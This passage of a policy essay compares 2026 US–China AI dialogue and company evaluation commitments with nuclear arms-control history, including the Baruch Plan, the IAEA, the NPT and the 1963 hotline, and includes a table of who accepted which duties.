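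In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the American government planned to advance the dialogue at the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

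Exchanging test methods may be hard. Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A good test for dangerous abilities may reveal to a rival which abilities a model has.

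| Step | Who accepted a duty | What they gave up | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nobody | Nothing, since the plan failed | An international authority, had it existed |
| IAEA, 1957 | Its member states | A share of the budget, and inspection only where a state asked for it or accepted it with supplies | IAEA inspectors, within the terms of each agreement |
| NPT, 1968 | Mainly the non-nuclear-weapon states | Nuclear weapons and the privacy of their civil nuclear industry | IAEA inspectors, by right |
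| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Some secrecy about their work | Evaluators whom the companies admit |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Some freedom in how they run their internal controls | An outside auditor |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | A little secrecy about incidents, if they use the channel | Neither government can inspect the other |

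The dialogue between the United States and China avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither side has to disarm or open its territory first. It is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons, and the NPT came five years later. The superpowers still disagreed about inspection in 1963, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings for AI with their dispute over a test ban. The United States and China are not yet arguing over how many inspections to allow.

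The companies' promises are closer to the IAEA's early inspections. Its 1957 Statute let states invite inspectors into their own plants years before the NPT made inspection a duty. Embedded evaluation could also begin as voluntary and become compulsory. If evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI for a few years without leaking secrets, other companies will find it harder to argue that outside checks are impossible, and a legislature could require them. Until then, a company can withdraw its invitation, and it has the strongest reason to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

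The IAEA also offered something to countries that were behind in nuclear technology, such as reactors for Japan and influence for India. The steps of September 2026 involve two governments and a handful of American companies. They include no comparable offer to other countries, though a chips agreement or a ban would eventually need those countries' cooperation.
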